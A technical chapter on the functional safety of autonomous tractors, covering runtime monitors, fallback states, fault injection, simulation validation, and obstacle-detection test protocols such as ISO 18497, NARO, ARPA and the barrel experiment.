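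A remote supervisor is too slow to be the main checker. If the video arrives half a second late, the supervisor takes 1.5 s to react and the command takes another half second to arrive, a tractor moving at 3 m/s travels 7.5 m before it starts to brake. *Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction* (De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo, 2025) describes a supervisor of off-road machinery who may oversee several machines and intervenes only when something happens. The paper's safety module is still a concept, and Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans* says that somebody has to build it to find out whether it is useful.

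### Monitoring the picture

A checker with its own sensor looks for obstacles independently of the network, whereas a runtime monitor checks whether the network's input, output or timing can be trusted. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts such monitors by what they detect, using the example of an aircraft that has to find a runway. On the tractor, one monitor would detect conditions outside the operating limits, such as visibility of 40 m. Another would detect input unlike the training data, such as a worker wrapped in a silver blanket. A third would detect input that resembles the training data but that the network handles badly, such as a worker kneeling over a pipe in ordinary daylight.

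Image quality is the easiest of these things to check. *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision* (Ingibergsson, Kraft and Schultz, 2017) tests simple rules, which an inspector can read line by line, on 406 pictures from a farm machine. One rule groups the pixels by brightness and finds the largest group. If that group holds more than 51% of the pixels, the rule classes the picture as bad, and if it holds less than 11%, as good. Anything in between produces a warning, so the machine can slow down instead of stopping.

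For sharpness, this rule reached a precision of 0.990 and a recall of 0.993, where 1 means no errors. Two other rules reached a precision of 0.857 and a perfect recall, the same scores as a rule that accepted every picture, because 58 of the 406 pictures were in the two lowest grades for sharpness. The scoring also did not count errors of one grade. Ingibergsson and colleagues note that this removed every error for under-exposed pictures and made the results look perfect.

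Monitors that learn to judge image quality are newer. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) tested one for farm machines on 1,592 pictures that were clear, dirty, foggy, rain-spotted or over-exposed. The monitor correctly classified 97.6 to 98.9% of them as safe or unsafe. MIRMI's *ICRA 2025* (2025), an interview about related work by the same group, mentions that realistic bad pictures were hard to produce.

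Accuracy counts missed bad pictures and false alarms together, although the two have very different consequences. If a monitor with 98% accuracy made only false alarms, it would raise 720 an hour at ten clear pictures a second. If it made only misses, it might accept most pictures of one kind of dirt. A manufacturer therefore needs to know both error rates for each kind of disturbance.

The tractor can respond to a poor picture by becoming more cautious instead of stopping. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a pedestrian detector should aim for accuracy on good pictures and for finding as many people as possible on poor ones. On the tractor, the detection threshold could drop from 0.5 to 0.3 when the lens is dirty. The network would then report the person in the grass whom it scored at 0.3, but it would also mistake more fence posts for people. Slowing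 down also helps, because at 1 m/s the tractor needs to detect a person only 5.7 m from the camera, compared with 10 m at full speed.

Some changes are too slow for a monitor to detect from single pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of growing plants, which gradually change an agricultural robot's surroundings. Each day's pictures resemble the previous day's, so comparing them does not reveal the change. The monitor has to compare weekly averages with the original training data.

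### Why a network can be confident and wrong

A classifier usually turns its raw outputs into percentages with a formula called softmax. For two classes with outputs a and b, the confidence in the first is

e^a/(e^a + e^b).

If a network's outputs are 5 for "grass" and 1 for "person", the softmax formula gives "grass" a confidence of 98.2%. Softmax only compares the available classes, so the confidence doesn't show whether the picture resembles either of them. Confidence can also rise without any new information. In a ReLU network with no added constants, doubling every input value doubles the outputs to 10 and 2, which raises the confidence to 99.97%.

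Missed people are an even harder case, because a detector that finds nobody produces no box and so no score to examine. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict these misses, which they call silent failures, in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, and rejects the image when the two diverge.

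On everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. In the pictures the monitor accepted, it found 84.5%, and the monitor's false-alarm rate was 5%. The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in pictures the monitor had passed as safe, while the tractor's requirement allows a miss in 0.1% of encounters. These two figures are not directly comparable, since the first counts people in single photographs and the second counts encounters. The false alarms would also rule out stopping for every rejected picture, because 5% of 36,000 frames an hour is 1,800.

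The monitor's advantage mostly disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Across six of them, including cartoons and tattoos, the detector found 34.2% of the people in pictures the monitor accepted, against 32.8% with a simpler monitor that measures the distance to the nearest training examples. In rain, snow and fog, which matter more to a farmer, the figures were 71.4% and 68.3%. Zimmermann and colleagues computed DINO's outputs in advance for efficiency, but a tractor would have to run DINO, a second large network, while driving.

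Another way to estimate uncertainty is to run several networks and see whether they agree. Running five networks one after another at 40 ms each takes 200 ms, which exceeds the tractor's 60 ms limit for inference. If the training pictures for all five included no kneeling workers, the networks may also all miss a kneeling worker and agree that nobody is there.

Comparing different sensors avoids some of this. If the lidar detects an object 8 m ahead and the camera network classifies the path as clear, the tractor can slow down until the two outputs match. This works well in a mown field, but in a crop the lidar detects an object almost all the time, so developers either accept constant alarms or restrict the comparison to the gaps between rows. The watchdog timer described earlier is enough to handle late results.

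### Sensors that fail together

If one event can disable two sensors (a common-cause failure), they give much less protection than their separate failure rates suggest. For example, when a tractor turns downwind, its own dust can drift in front of it. The camera then loses contrast, and the lidar's light bounces off the dust before it reaches a person.

A lidar that treats dust as an obstacle will stop the tractor, which is safe but annoying. Filtering out thin, scattered reflections can reduce these stops, but it may also remove a person half hidden by the dust. A safer rule requires the lidar to measure the ground ahead before the path counts as clear. If it cannot find the ground at 8 m, the tractor slows down.

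Less visible connections also cause joint failures. The camera and lidar may share a fuse, a clock or a bracket that a branch can bend. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the two isolated programs run on one chip. The network also steers using the same lidar distances as the decision module, so if the lidar overestimated distances, both would receive wrong data.

For the tractor, adding a radar would help more than adding a second lidar because dust hardly affects radar. Mounting sensors at different heights helps against mud. The team should then test the sensors together in real dust, since separate tests cannot show how often they fail at the same time.

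### Where the tractor should end up

The minimal-risk condition is the stable state that the fallback is meant to reach. In most fields that is a standstill, but some situations need something else. These are examples for the tractor, assuming that nobody is in its path:

| Situation | Problem with just stopping | Minimal-risk condition |
|---|---|---|
| Flat field | None | Standstill with the parking brake on |
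| Steep, wet slope | The tractor may slide with locked wheels | Standstill on flatter ground |
| Implement in the ground | Usually none, as the soil helps to hold the tractor | Standstill with the implement down |
| Running power take-off | The implement keeps turning | Standstill with the shaft disengaged and at rest |
| Dry stubble, hot engine | The exhaust can set straw alight | Standstill on bare soil, engine off |
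| Public track | Other vehicles may hit the tractor | Standstill beyond the track |

Slowing down early is often the best protection on a slope. With a friction coefficient of 0.2 on a 10° slope, the tractor needs 21 m to stop from 3 m/s but only 2.7 m from 1 m/s. If a monitor raises a mild alarm near the top, the tractor should slow down before it starts the descent. If the tractor is already on the slope when the alarm is raised, it should keep its tines in the soil for extra drag and creep along the planned path to flatter ground.

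When the implement itself is the danger, lifting it is better than stopping. If the tractor loses its exact position near a buried irrigation pipe, for example, raising the tines removes the threat to the pipe, while stopping leaves them in the ground beside it. But a raised implement can come down on somebody, so the tractor should lower it after reaching a safe place.

The control software should disengage the power take-off, the shaft that drives a mower or similar implement, as soon as the fallback begins. This is because heavy blades can keep turning for some time after the tractor has stopped, and someone approaching a silent, stationary tractor may not expect them to be moving.

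On dry stubble, the tractor can lift the cultivator and reverse about 10 m onto soil it has just tilled, where there is less straw to burn. At 0.5 m/s this takes 20 s, and the tractor can stop within 30 cm on flat ground. The ground is drivable because the tractor has just crossed it, but somebody may have walked up behind, so the tractor needs a working rear sensor. If it has touched a person, it should not move at all, since reversing could make the injury worse.

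Any manoeuvre that keeps the tractor moving needs a sensor that the original fault has not affected. If no such sensor exists, the tractor has to stop where it is. The operating limits then have to exclude places where stopping would be dangerous, such as dry stubble on days of high fire risk. For a track, the simplest rule is that the tractor does not start crossing unless it can finish. ISO's series does not cover public roads, so the manufacturer cannot rely on it for the crossing.

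### Who may restart it

A tractor that has stopped for an obstacle should not restart just because the path ahead is clear. If it stopped for a worker, she might then crawl under the cultivator to pull out a stone. The front lidar would measure a clear path, and if the tractor restarted by itself, it would drag the cultivator over her.

A farmer could restart the example tractor remotely if the cause of the stop is known and live video covers the whole machine, including the space behind and under the implement. After contact, a tilt alarm or a power take-off fault, somebody would have to walk round the tractor and restart it on site. In both cases a horn would sound for several seconds before the tractor moves. The software can return the tractor to full speed without a person only if it has slowed down without stopping, for example once a patch of dust has cleared and both sensors have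 worked normally for 10 s.

Everyone who might press the button has to know these rules, so the Australian *Code of Practice* (2021) for field machinery with autonomous functions addresses buyers, users and farm supervisors as well as designers.

### The price of false stops

Even a detector that raises only one false alarm in 100,000 frames can cause frequent stops. At ten frames a second, a tractor processes 36,000 frames an hour, so if each false alarm causes a stop, it makes 0.36 unnecessary stops an hour, or 3.6 in a ten-hour day. A supervisor with ten tractors would have to deal with 36 unnecessary stops a day, about one every 17 minutes.

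Waiting for more frames before confirming an object removes some false detections but delays the response. If the tracker needs five frames instead of two, confirmation takes 0.3 s longer. In that time the tractor travels another 0.9 m and a person walking towards it covers another 0.5 m, so the required detection distance rises from 10 m to about 11.4 m. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s would travel another 3 m during the same delay.

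The tractor can avoid part of this trade-off by starting to slow after two frames and braking to a full stop only after five. A glint then slows the tractor only briefly, and a real person still gets most of the benefit of early braking. The team has to recalculate the stopping distance for this two-stage response.

Over a working year of 1,000 hours, the tractor makes 360 false stops. If it also stops for 20 people, about 95% of its stops are false. A farmer who repeatedly crosses the field to check on the tractor may not only ignore the alerts but also raise the detection threshold or tape over the sensor that seems to cause the false stops. The false stops hurt nobody directly, but either change leaves the tractor less safe than its test results suggest.

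*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only when necessary, because needless interventions make the system less available. On farm machines they are also a safety problem, because operators may defeat a monitor that keeps stopping the tractor. ISO's part 1 covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, which includes this. The safety requirements should therefore limit false stops as well as the miss rate. The software should also record every override and changed threshold, so the manufacturer can learn about a problem before somebody gets hurt.

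### Injecting faults

The fallback rarely acts in normal work, so waiting for natural faults would take years. Testers cause them deliberately instead, a method called fault injection. For each fault they write down the expected response and its time limit before the test. The limits below are assumed values for the example tractor:

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked lens | Cover a quarter, half, then all of the glass with mud | Slow down or stop within 1 s |
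| Frozen frame | Send the same picture again with new timestamps | Stop within 0.5 s |
| Lost positioning | Disconnect the antenna, then separately shift the position by 1 cm a second | Stop before crossing the boundary |
| Overloaded processor | Run programs that occupy the processor and memory | Watchdog stops the tractor |
| Memory bit flips | Change random bits in the network's stored numbers | Detect the change or give a safe output |
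| Lost radio link | Switch off the transmitter | Disable remote restart and continue or stop, as specified |

A simple watchdog doesn't detect a frozen image with new timestamps, because the messages still arrive on time. Ingibergsson and colleagues check for movement between frames, but there may also be no movement when the tractor is stationary. Checking whether frames are exactly identical works better, since sensor noise makes two real exposures differ in at least some pixels.

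The slow position shift is a more revealing test than the disconnected antenna. A complete loss of signal is easy to detect, but after five minutes of drift the tractor is 3 m from the position its software calculates, and the geofence still raises no alarm. Comparing the satellite position with wheel movement can catch this drift if the comparison covers minutes as well as seconds.

The effect of a bit flip depends on the number format and on which bit flips. In the 32-bit number 0.5, flipping the least significant bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10^38. In an 8-bit engine with a step of 0.047, the worst flip changes a value by about 6. Most random flips will have no visible effect, so testers need to try many. If 300 random flips produce no dangerous output, up to 1% of flips could still be dangerous, by the rule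 of three. Recomputing the checksum of the stored network every few seconds detects changed weights directly, but it doesn't detect flips in the temporary values computed for the current frame.

How to test the radio link depends on what the link is for. If the farmer's stop button is part of a safety function, the tractor has to stop when it loses contact. In a valley with poor reception, it will often stop when nothing is wrong. If the link carries only video and alerts, the tractor can continue without contact, but if it stops, nobody should be able to restart it until the video is back.

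Testers should inject each fault at difficult moments, such as on the steepest permitted slope, halfway through a turn or just as a test dummy comes into range. They should record the time to the response, the distance travelled and the final state, including whether the power take-off has stopped turning. They should also combine faults that could share a cause, such as a camera and a lidar both blocked by mud.

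The last fault test disables the checker. With the lidar's stop signal disconnected, the tractor still behaves correctly in normal driving because the network finds the obstacles, so the fault can stay hidden until the network misses someone. The tractor therefore needs to test the checker at every start, for example by confirming that the lidar detects a fixed marker on the tractor's frame and that the resulting stop command raises the pressure in the brake line.

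## Testing the whole vehicle in simulation and on the test ground

A tractor can pass separate tests of its network, timing and fallback and still hit someone because of the way these parts work together. Hard braking might tip the tractor's nose down, for example, so that the camera points at the ground and the tracker loses the person. Only a test that includes the vehicle's own motion can reveal such a fault. Teams usually test in four stages:

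| Stage | What is real | What it adds | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recordings | Sensor data | Many real scenes for every new software version | What happens once the vehicle reacts |
| Closed-loop simulation | Driving software | The effects of braking and steering, even in dangerous scenes | Whether real plants, dust and soil behave the same way |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and the vehicle's computer | Delays, overload and communication faults | Real optics, brakes and ground |
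| Staged vehicle tests | Everything except the person | Real detection and stopping distances | Rare failures, because the runs are few |

### Where replay stops working

In a replay, the software receives recorded sensor data, so its commands don't affect what it receives next. Suppose the team recorded the example tractor driving towards a dummy at 3 m/s, and in the replay new software commands a speed of 1 m/s when the dummy is 12 m away. If the tractor slowed at once, it would be 11 m from the dummy a second later, but the recording shows the dummy at 9 m. After four seconds, the recorded tractor has reached the dummy, while a tractor that had slowed would still be 8 m away.

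A replay is valid only until the new software would have acted differently from the driver or software in the recording. That is long enough to measure where the tracker first confirms a person, but not to test whether the tractor keeps braking afterwards.

Replay can also hide steering errors that build up. If a network steers 2° to the left of the row, a tractor moving at 3 m/s drifts sideways by 10 cm a second and is half a metre off course after five seconds. But if a human driver kept the tractor on the row during the recording, all 50 pictures from those five seconds show it well centred, and the network makes the same small error 50 times. *Verti-Bench* (2025), an off-road driving benchmark, concludes that mobility tests have to use the path the vehicle takes as it drives, instead of one recorded beforehand.

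Farm machines also change the field. dSPACE, a company that sells simulation software, points out that replay is of limited use for harvesters because a farmer can cut a crop only once.

Better scores make replay more useful for choosing between software versions. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared scores on recorded data with how well a car drove. In simulation, a score that weights each error by uncertainty had the best overall correlation with driving performance. The tractor's team could use such a score to decide which versions to test further, but the correlation doesn't prove that any version will stop the tractor in time.

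### Simulating a field

A closed-loop simulator generates sensor data, passes them to the driving software, moves a model of the vehicle according to the resulting commands, and generates new data from the new position. It can repeat dangerous scenarios, such as a child running in front of the tractor, many times without risk to anyone. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, judged a simulator by what it was used to test. One that is adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. A simple simulator can show whether the tractor's decision code responds to a confirmed detection of a person, but a much better one is needed to test whether the network detects a person in maize.

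Vegetation is difficult to simulate partly because a lidar beam widens with distance. With an assumed spread of 3 milliradians, the beam is at least 3 cm wide at 10 m, so part of it can hit a leaf and the rest a jacket behind it. The sensor may then report the distance to either one or a distance in between. If a simulator treats the beam as an infinitely thin line, the line hits only one of them, so the simulator never produces the in-between distance. Goodin (2018) describes a lidar simulator for off-road vehicles that models the widening beam, but its validation is a qualitative comparison with previously published experiments.

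A tractor that may push through grass also needs a simulator in which the grass bends and uncovers whatever is behind it. The crop models in *Agri-Sim* (2026), a greenhouse simulator, reproduce appearance and collision shape but not deformation.

Simulated dust has to affect every sensor at once. With 50 m visibility, a person 10 m away keeps 55% of their contrast in the camera image. Lidar light crosses the same dust twice, so if the dust weakens it as much as visible light, only 30% of the usual signal comes back. A simulator that adds haze to the camera image but not to the lidar data makes the fallback look better than it is. The dust should also come from the simulated tractor and drift with the wind, because a uniform haze cannot reproduce a tractor turning into its own cloud.

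Copying a sensor's data sheet into the simulator can also give poor results. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) compared three set-ups of the CARLA driving simulator with a real sensor by counting the lidar points that fell on objects at different distances. The simple set-up based on the data sheet matched worst, and the one with the sensor's actual, uneven beam angles matched best.

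Beam spacing matters most for small, distant people. In an example with assumed values, a worker crouching to 0.9 m at a distance of 24 m fills about 2.1° of the vertical view. Only one or two beams hit her if the sensor spreads 32 beams evenly over 40°, compared with about six if the beams near the horizon are 0.33° apart.

In simulation, the soil model determines how far the tractor slides. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) used a tyre model tuned to measurements on fine-grained dry soil at a research centre in Michigan. Tuning to measurements is sound practice, but the model represents that soil and provides little information about wet clay. The simulation also left out sensor noise, communication delays and the planner's computing time, and did not use the simulated brakes. It could be used to test a planner at high speed, which was its purpose, but not to establish a tractor's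 stopping distance.

### Searching for the point of failure

Most simulated approaches to an obstacle are uninformative because the tractor stops with plenty of room or has no chance of stopping. The useful ones are near the boundary between these outcomes. A simple way to find that boundary is to vary the conditions systematically. *Off-Road Autonomy Validation Using Scalable Digital Twin Simulations Within High-Performance Computing Clusters* (2024) did this by running many simulations in parallel to expose weaknesses in perception, planning and control. Five factors with ten values each make 100,000 combinations. At 30 s a run, they would take about 35 days on one computer or a little over eight hours on 100.

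Halving the interval takes far fewer runs. Suppose a person steps out in front of the example tractor on flat ground and stands still. The tractor hits them if they appear 2 m ahead and stops in time if they appear 4 m ahead, so the team tries 3 m next, then keeps testing the middle of whichever half contains the boundary. Five of these runs narrow the interval to about 6 cm. The team can then repeat the search on a slope, in dust or with a kneeling person to see which change moves the boundary most.

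The stopping-distance formula puts this boundary at 2.65 m, which the team can use to check the simulator. The tractor's latency budget allows 120 ms for preprocessing, inference, planning and the vehicle network. If the simulator left out these delays, the boundary would move to about 2.3 m, and the simulation would wrongly show that the tractor can stop for someone 2.5 m ahead.

Halving works only if there is a single boundary. A network that detects a person at 12 m, loses them at 9 m and finds them again at 5 m can produce several boundaries, so the team should scatter extra runs over the whole range. It should also repeat the runs near each boundary, because simulators can give different results for the same scenario. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls this flakiness and distinguishes it from the difference between simulation and reality. The share of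 failures in such a search does not measure the miss rate, because the team chose scenarios that were likely to fail.

### Comparing simulated and real runs

To check how accurate a simulator is, the team drives a set of real approaches to a dummy and recreates each one in the simulator with the same speed, slope, light and dummy position. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) reviews several ways of comparing such pairs. One is to replay the recorded commands in the simulator and measure how far the simulated path departs from the real one. Another is to calculate the correlation between real and simulated performance.

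Simulated results can correlate highly with real ones and still be dangerously wrong. If the tractor needs 2.7, 3.0 and 3.6 m to stop on three slopes and the simulator gives 1.7, 2.0 and 2.6 m, the correlation is perfect, but every simulated stop is a metre too short. The team therefore needs to set a limit on the error itself before making the comparison. It also needs to compare simulated and real runs in difficult conditions. *Demonstrating HOUND* (2023), which presents a small off-road research vehicle, tested its simulator's predictions against about 100 s of real driving on flat outdoor tiles. Good agreement there would be little evidence that the simulator is accurate in mud.

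*Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) pairs individual rocks in real and synthetic images of lunar terrain and compares how well a detector performs on the two rocks in each pair. A tractor team could check its simulator the same way, using people instead of rocks. This is more informative than comparing average scores, because a simulator that makes standing people too hard to detect and kneeling people too easy could still match the real average.

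*CropCraft* (2025) tested networks trained only on computer-generated crops on pictures of real ones. Mean intersection over union fell by 10.6% on one real dataset and 9.2% on another. Networks trained on real pictures from the second dataset also did poorly on the first. The average fall of 9.9% applies to networks trained on synthetic pictures and tested on real ones. It cannot be used to correct a miss rate from a simulated test, where the network has usually been trained on real pictures and is tested on synthetic ones.

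When simulation and reality disagree, replacing one simulated part at a time can show why. *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025) used six levels of realism for a drone that searches fields. The first was fully simulated. Later levels added real object positions, a map made from aerial pictures, and a detector run on sections cropped from those pictures, and the sixth used the real drone. If a tractor's stopping distance jumps when the real brakes replace the simulated ones, the team knows to repair the brake model.

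Paired runs can also make a small number of field tests more precise. Suppose the team has 100 real stops, a simulated twin of each, and 10,000 further simulated stops from the same range of conditions. If the twins stopped 10 cm shorter on average than the 10,000, the real runs were probably somewhat easy too, so the team raises its estimate of the real average by part of those 10 cm. With enough simulated runs, this multiplies the variance of the estimate by

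1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. *Sim2Val* (2025), which applies this method to road driving, reports a ρ² of 0.57 for one score at intersections. At that value, 100 real runs would give an average as precise as 230 runs without simulation.

The method works much better for stopping distances than for misses. If the tractor missed nobody in the 100 real approaches, every real result is the same, so there is no variation to correlate with the simulated results. Many farm simulators have not yet been tested with paired runs. *Agri-Sim* reports completing 86% of simulated picking tasks, but it includes no experiments with a physical robot and describes real-world performance as unestablished.

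### Adding the real computer

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulator sends camera images to the tractor's own computer, which sends real brake and steering commands back. The test therefore includes the compiled inference engine, the operating system and the competition for memory. It also suits most fault injection, because a computer that freezes on a bench cannot injure anyone.

The simulator should run on a separate machine, as *Demonstrating HOUND* recommends, so that it doesn't add to the load on the vehicle's computer. It must also run in real time. Some simulators pause until the driving software responds, which makes runs repeatable but hides delays. If the computer stalls for 300 ms, a real tractor moving at 3 m/s would travel 90 cm, but the tractor in such a simulator would stay where it is.

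Sending images in through the camera cable leaves the lens and exposure untested. The team can point the camera at a screen instead, but an ordinary screen is far too dim to imitate low sun. The brakes are usually simulated too, so the 130 ms for brake pressure to build up remains an assumption unless the team connects the real valve.

As an intermediate step, the real tractor can drive across an empty field while software inserts a virtual person into its sensor data. The tractor brakes on real soil without putting anyone in danger, but the picture of the person is still artificial. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares such mixed set-ups with pure simulation and fully real tests on one small vehicle, separately for actuation, perception and behaviour. All the driving took place indoors, so the comparison does not cover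 soil or crops.

### Staged tests and ISO's five methods

The real vehicle should first approach a soft dummy in its path at about 1 m/s, with a driver on board keeping a hand on the emergency stop. The team raises the speed only when the measured stopping distance agrees with the calculated one. If the example tractor needs 3.4 m on flat ground at 3 m/s instead of the calculated 2.65 m, the extra 75 cm could come from 250 ms of additional delay or from weaker braking, and a pressure sensor in the brake line shows which.

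Part 4 of ISO's farm machinery series divides verification into five methods and sets the minimum combination for each requirement in the other parts:

| Method | What it involves | Example for the tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection or observation | Looking or listening without special equipment | Hearing the horn before a restart |
| Measurement | Comparing physical values with limits | Checking the brake pressure |
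| Test | Running the machine or its parts in normal and abnormal conditions | Driving at a dummy, injecting a fault |
| Simulation | Virtual evaluation under expected environmental and operating stresses | Repeating approaches on a wet slope |
| Analysis | Evaluating the design and the other results | Drawing a fault tree for "does not stop" |

ISO also requires the manufacturer to evaluate whether the tests and simulations, including their set-up and conditions, were appropriate. A manufacturer who relies on a simulator must therefore justify that choice, and paired runs are a good way to do so. The annexes on test objects and example procedures are optional.

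### The barrel experiment

A staged test needs an object that every test site can reproduce. The draft of the first ISO 18497 used a barrel-shaped obstacle meant to represent the head and torso of a seated person. *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines* (Steen, Christiansen and colleagues, 2016) showed how a camera system could learn to detect this obstacle and nothing else.

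The team at Aarhus University filmed the barrel with a phone in five short videos and took 437 frames from them. They used the frames to retrain AlexNet, an image classifier previously trained on everyday photographs. The training set contained 1,925 image patches with the barrel and 11,550 without it, and training took one to two hours on a single graphics card. The software searched each image at 13 scales to find the barrel both near and far away.

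They then tested the network on recordings from a mower's sensor kit as it drove towards and past stationary obstacles. The recordings, made on three dates, included people as well as the barrel.

| | Row crops | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches to the barrel | 14 | 8 |
| Approaches in which the network found it | 14 | 8 |
| Distance at first detection | 10 to 20 m, average 14.6 m | About 6 m |
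| Share of labelled barrels found, frame by frame | 36.7% | 28.1% |
| Share of detections that were correct | 99.96% | 90.8% |

The network detected the barrel in every approach, even when grass hid much of it. It did not detect the people in the same pictures, which Steen and colleagues expected because they had trained it only on the barrel. The low frame-by-frame detection rates come mostly from barrels beyond the network's range. Most of the false detections in grass were of the tractor itself, which was always in view.

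The draft demanded a success rate of 99.99%, but Steen and colleagues found it unclear how to measure this. They compared it with the share of detections that were correct, which is a poor measure of safety because missing a barrel doesn't lower it. If each approach to the barrel counts as one trial, the system succeeded in 22 out of 22. That rules out only miss rates above 12.7% with 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.127)^22 is about 0.05. Demonstrating 99.99% would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss, or 1,000 hours of driving at two minutes per approach.

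The result also depends on the required distance. The example tractor has to detect a person 7.6 m from its front. Under that requirement, all eight grass approaches would count as misses, because detection occurred at about 6 m.

Manufacturers are unlikely to sell a barrel detector, and the experiment used recordings, its software didn't run in real time, and no vehicle had to stop. But ordinary development can lead to a milder version of the same problem if engineers test every new network on the same barrel and keep the ones that pass, because they gradually select for finding barrels. Steen and colleagues acknowledge that the barrel still makes sense for sensors that measure shape and distance. For cameras, they recommend life-like dummies that stand, sit and lie, and perhaps animals too, but they warn that even these cannot guarantee detection of real obstacles.

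### The Japanese and French protocols

*Autonomous Agri-machinery Test (tractors)* (2021), from Japan's National Agriculture and Food Research Organization (NARO), still uses the barrel, with a body 380 mm wide and a head 140 mm wide. The test is for tractors that an operator supervises from in or near the field. On flat pavement, the tractor drives at its maximum permitted speed towards barrels on its centre line and at both outer edges of the tractor and implement, first forwards and then in reverse. It must give a warning when a barrel enters the warning zone, and stop without touching the barrel when it enters the hazard zone.

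NARO also checks that the tractor stops if it loses contact with the operator's control device, and that it stays inside a work area of at least 50 by 20 m while doing a complete job. An optional test checks that a parked tractor won't start when a barrel is in its hazard zone. The protocol doesn't specify how many times to repeat each test or require tests in rain or dust. One pass at each of the three positions in both directions makes six approaches. Six approaches without a miss would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%, even for barrels on pavement. Slides from MHLW, Japan's labour ministry, also list inspections for robot rice transplanters and combine harvesters, and research into which environmental factors affect how accurately sensors detect people.

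France's Agricultural Robot Performance Assessment (ARPA) has four safety protocols, which Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, compare with the Japanese tests:

| Protocol | Set-up | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA 1 | Standard obstacle ahead and to the sides, undisturbed conditions | Give an alarm and stop before contact |
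| ARPA 2 | Standard obstacle in a fog and rain chamber, robot stationary | Detect it at the edges of the hazard and warning zones |
| ARPA 3 | Irregular, whale-shaped field with sharp and blunt corners | Stay inside, even when its planned path crosses the edge |
| ARPA 4 | Heated child dummy in a field or between orchard rows | Stop before contact |

AgrifoodTEF, the European network that offers the tests, describes in *ARPA 1* about three days of runs in which a laser tracker measures the robot's motion. An annex to part 4 of ISO's series also includes this procedure among its examples. According to AgrifoodTEF's *ARPA 2*, the chamber in Clermont-Ferrand produces five levels of rain, and any missed obstacle counts as a safety failure. Testers first run the chamber without an obstacle, which reveals systems that mistake rain for one. The robot doesn't move, so the test doesn't cover braking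 or spray from its own wheels.

ARPA 4 is the test that most directly addresses the problem raised by the barrel experiment. The child dummy stands, lies along the robot's path or lies across it. AgrifoodTEF's *ARPA 4* describes a test that takes about five days and uses artificial crop rows. The customer alone owns the report, so farmers see the results only if the manufacturer releases them. No ARPA results for a named robot seem to be public.

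A robot can pass a British test procedure even if it sometimes misses obstacles or detects them late. ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure* (2025) requires detection in at least 95% of trials, no collisions, a clearance of at least 300 mm and at most 0.5 s from detection to control action. In 20 trials, a robot could miss one detection if it still avoided a collision. A robot that misses 10% of obstacles would meet the detection requirement in 39% of such 20-trial tests. ARRNet's half second also starts only at detection, whereas the example tractor's half second starts when the person appears and includes the brakes.

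### Towards a common test code

Since 1959, the OECD has run voluntary test codes for ordinary tractors that let countries recognise each other's results. *Study of standards and procedures*, by the French research institute INRAE, describes the institute's work with the OECD on a draft protocol for autonomous farm vehicles that could build on existing national tests. In December 2025, the responsible OECD group's mandate was still to "explore the feasibility" of a common code, according to the OECD's *Tractor Codes Sub-Working Groups* (2025). By April 2026, the group's task was to draft one for tractors, according to its chair, Silleli, in *Agricultural Robots with Safety Issues* (2026).

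The draft methods Silleli presented include a boundary test, run at maximum speed with an implement attached, in a field large enough for ten or more turns. Another test, similar to NARO's optional one, checks that a parked tractor doesn't start when an obstacle is in its hazard zone. A common code would save manufacturers from repeating tests in each country, but it will still have the weakness Steen and colleagues exposed if the barrel remains its only obstacle.

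### What a network can learn about a dummy

A test with a child dummy is harder to exploit than one with a barrel, because a network that has learnt the dummy's shape will probably detect some real children too. But the dummy is still one object with one set of clothes, a stiff posture and a known temperature. If the training pictures include earlier tests at the same site, the network may also learn that a gap in the site's artificial crop rows means "person".

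The dummy's clothes affect lidar as well. For *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues (2021) started with a child dummy made for testing driver assistance in cars. Its standard, which ARPA 4 also uses, specifies clothes and skin that reflect 40 to 60% of near-infrared light. A standard for driverless industrial trucks specifies 2 to 6%, so the team dressed the dummy in black cotton that reflected less than 2%. A surface that reflects 50% returns 25 times as much light as one that reflects 2%. Because the returned light falls roughly with the square of the distance, a lidar that can barely detect the bright dummy at 25 m might detect the dark one only within 5 m.

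A team built an outdoor test stand on a farm to run day and night for a year. The stand moves 15 sensor systems at 2 m/s and a dummy at 2.3 m/s, and it starts new tests when the weather changes. The tests produce a map for each system of where it detects the dummy in each kind of weather. If the map has a gap, the team either rules out using the system in that weather or combines the system with another sensor. The paper describes the method but gives no detection results, and the stand covers at most 5.75 m, less than the 10 m needed for the example tractor.

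Test sites can make it harder for a network to learn their dummies by keeping several that manufacturers never see, and by changing the dummies' clothes, postures and positions between tests. They should also drive the vehicle toward the dummy's stand or cable with no dummy attached, to check whether the network stops the vehicle for the equipment alone. The manufacturer should disclose whether its training images include the dummy or the site.

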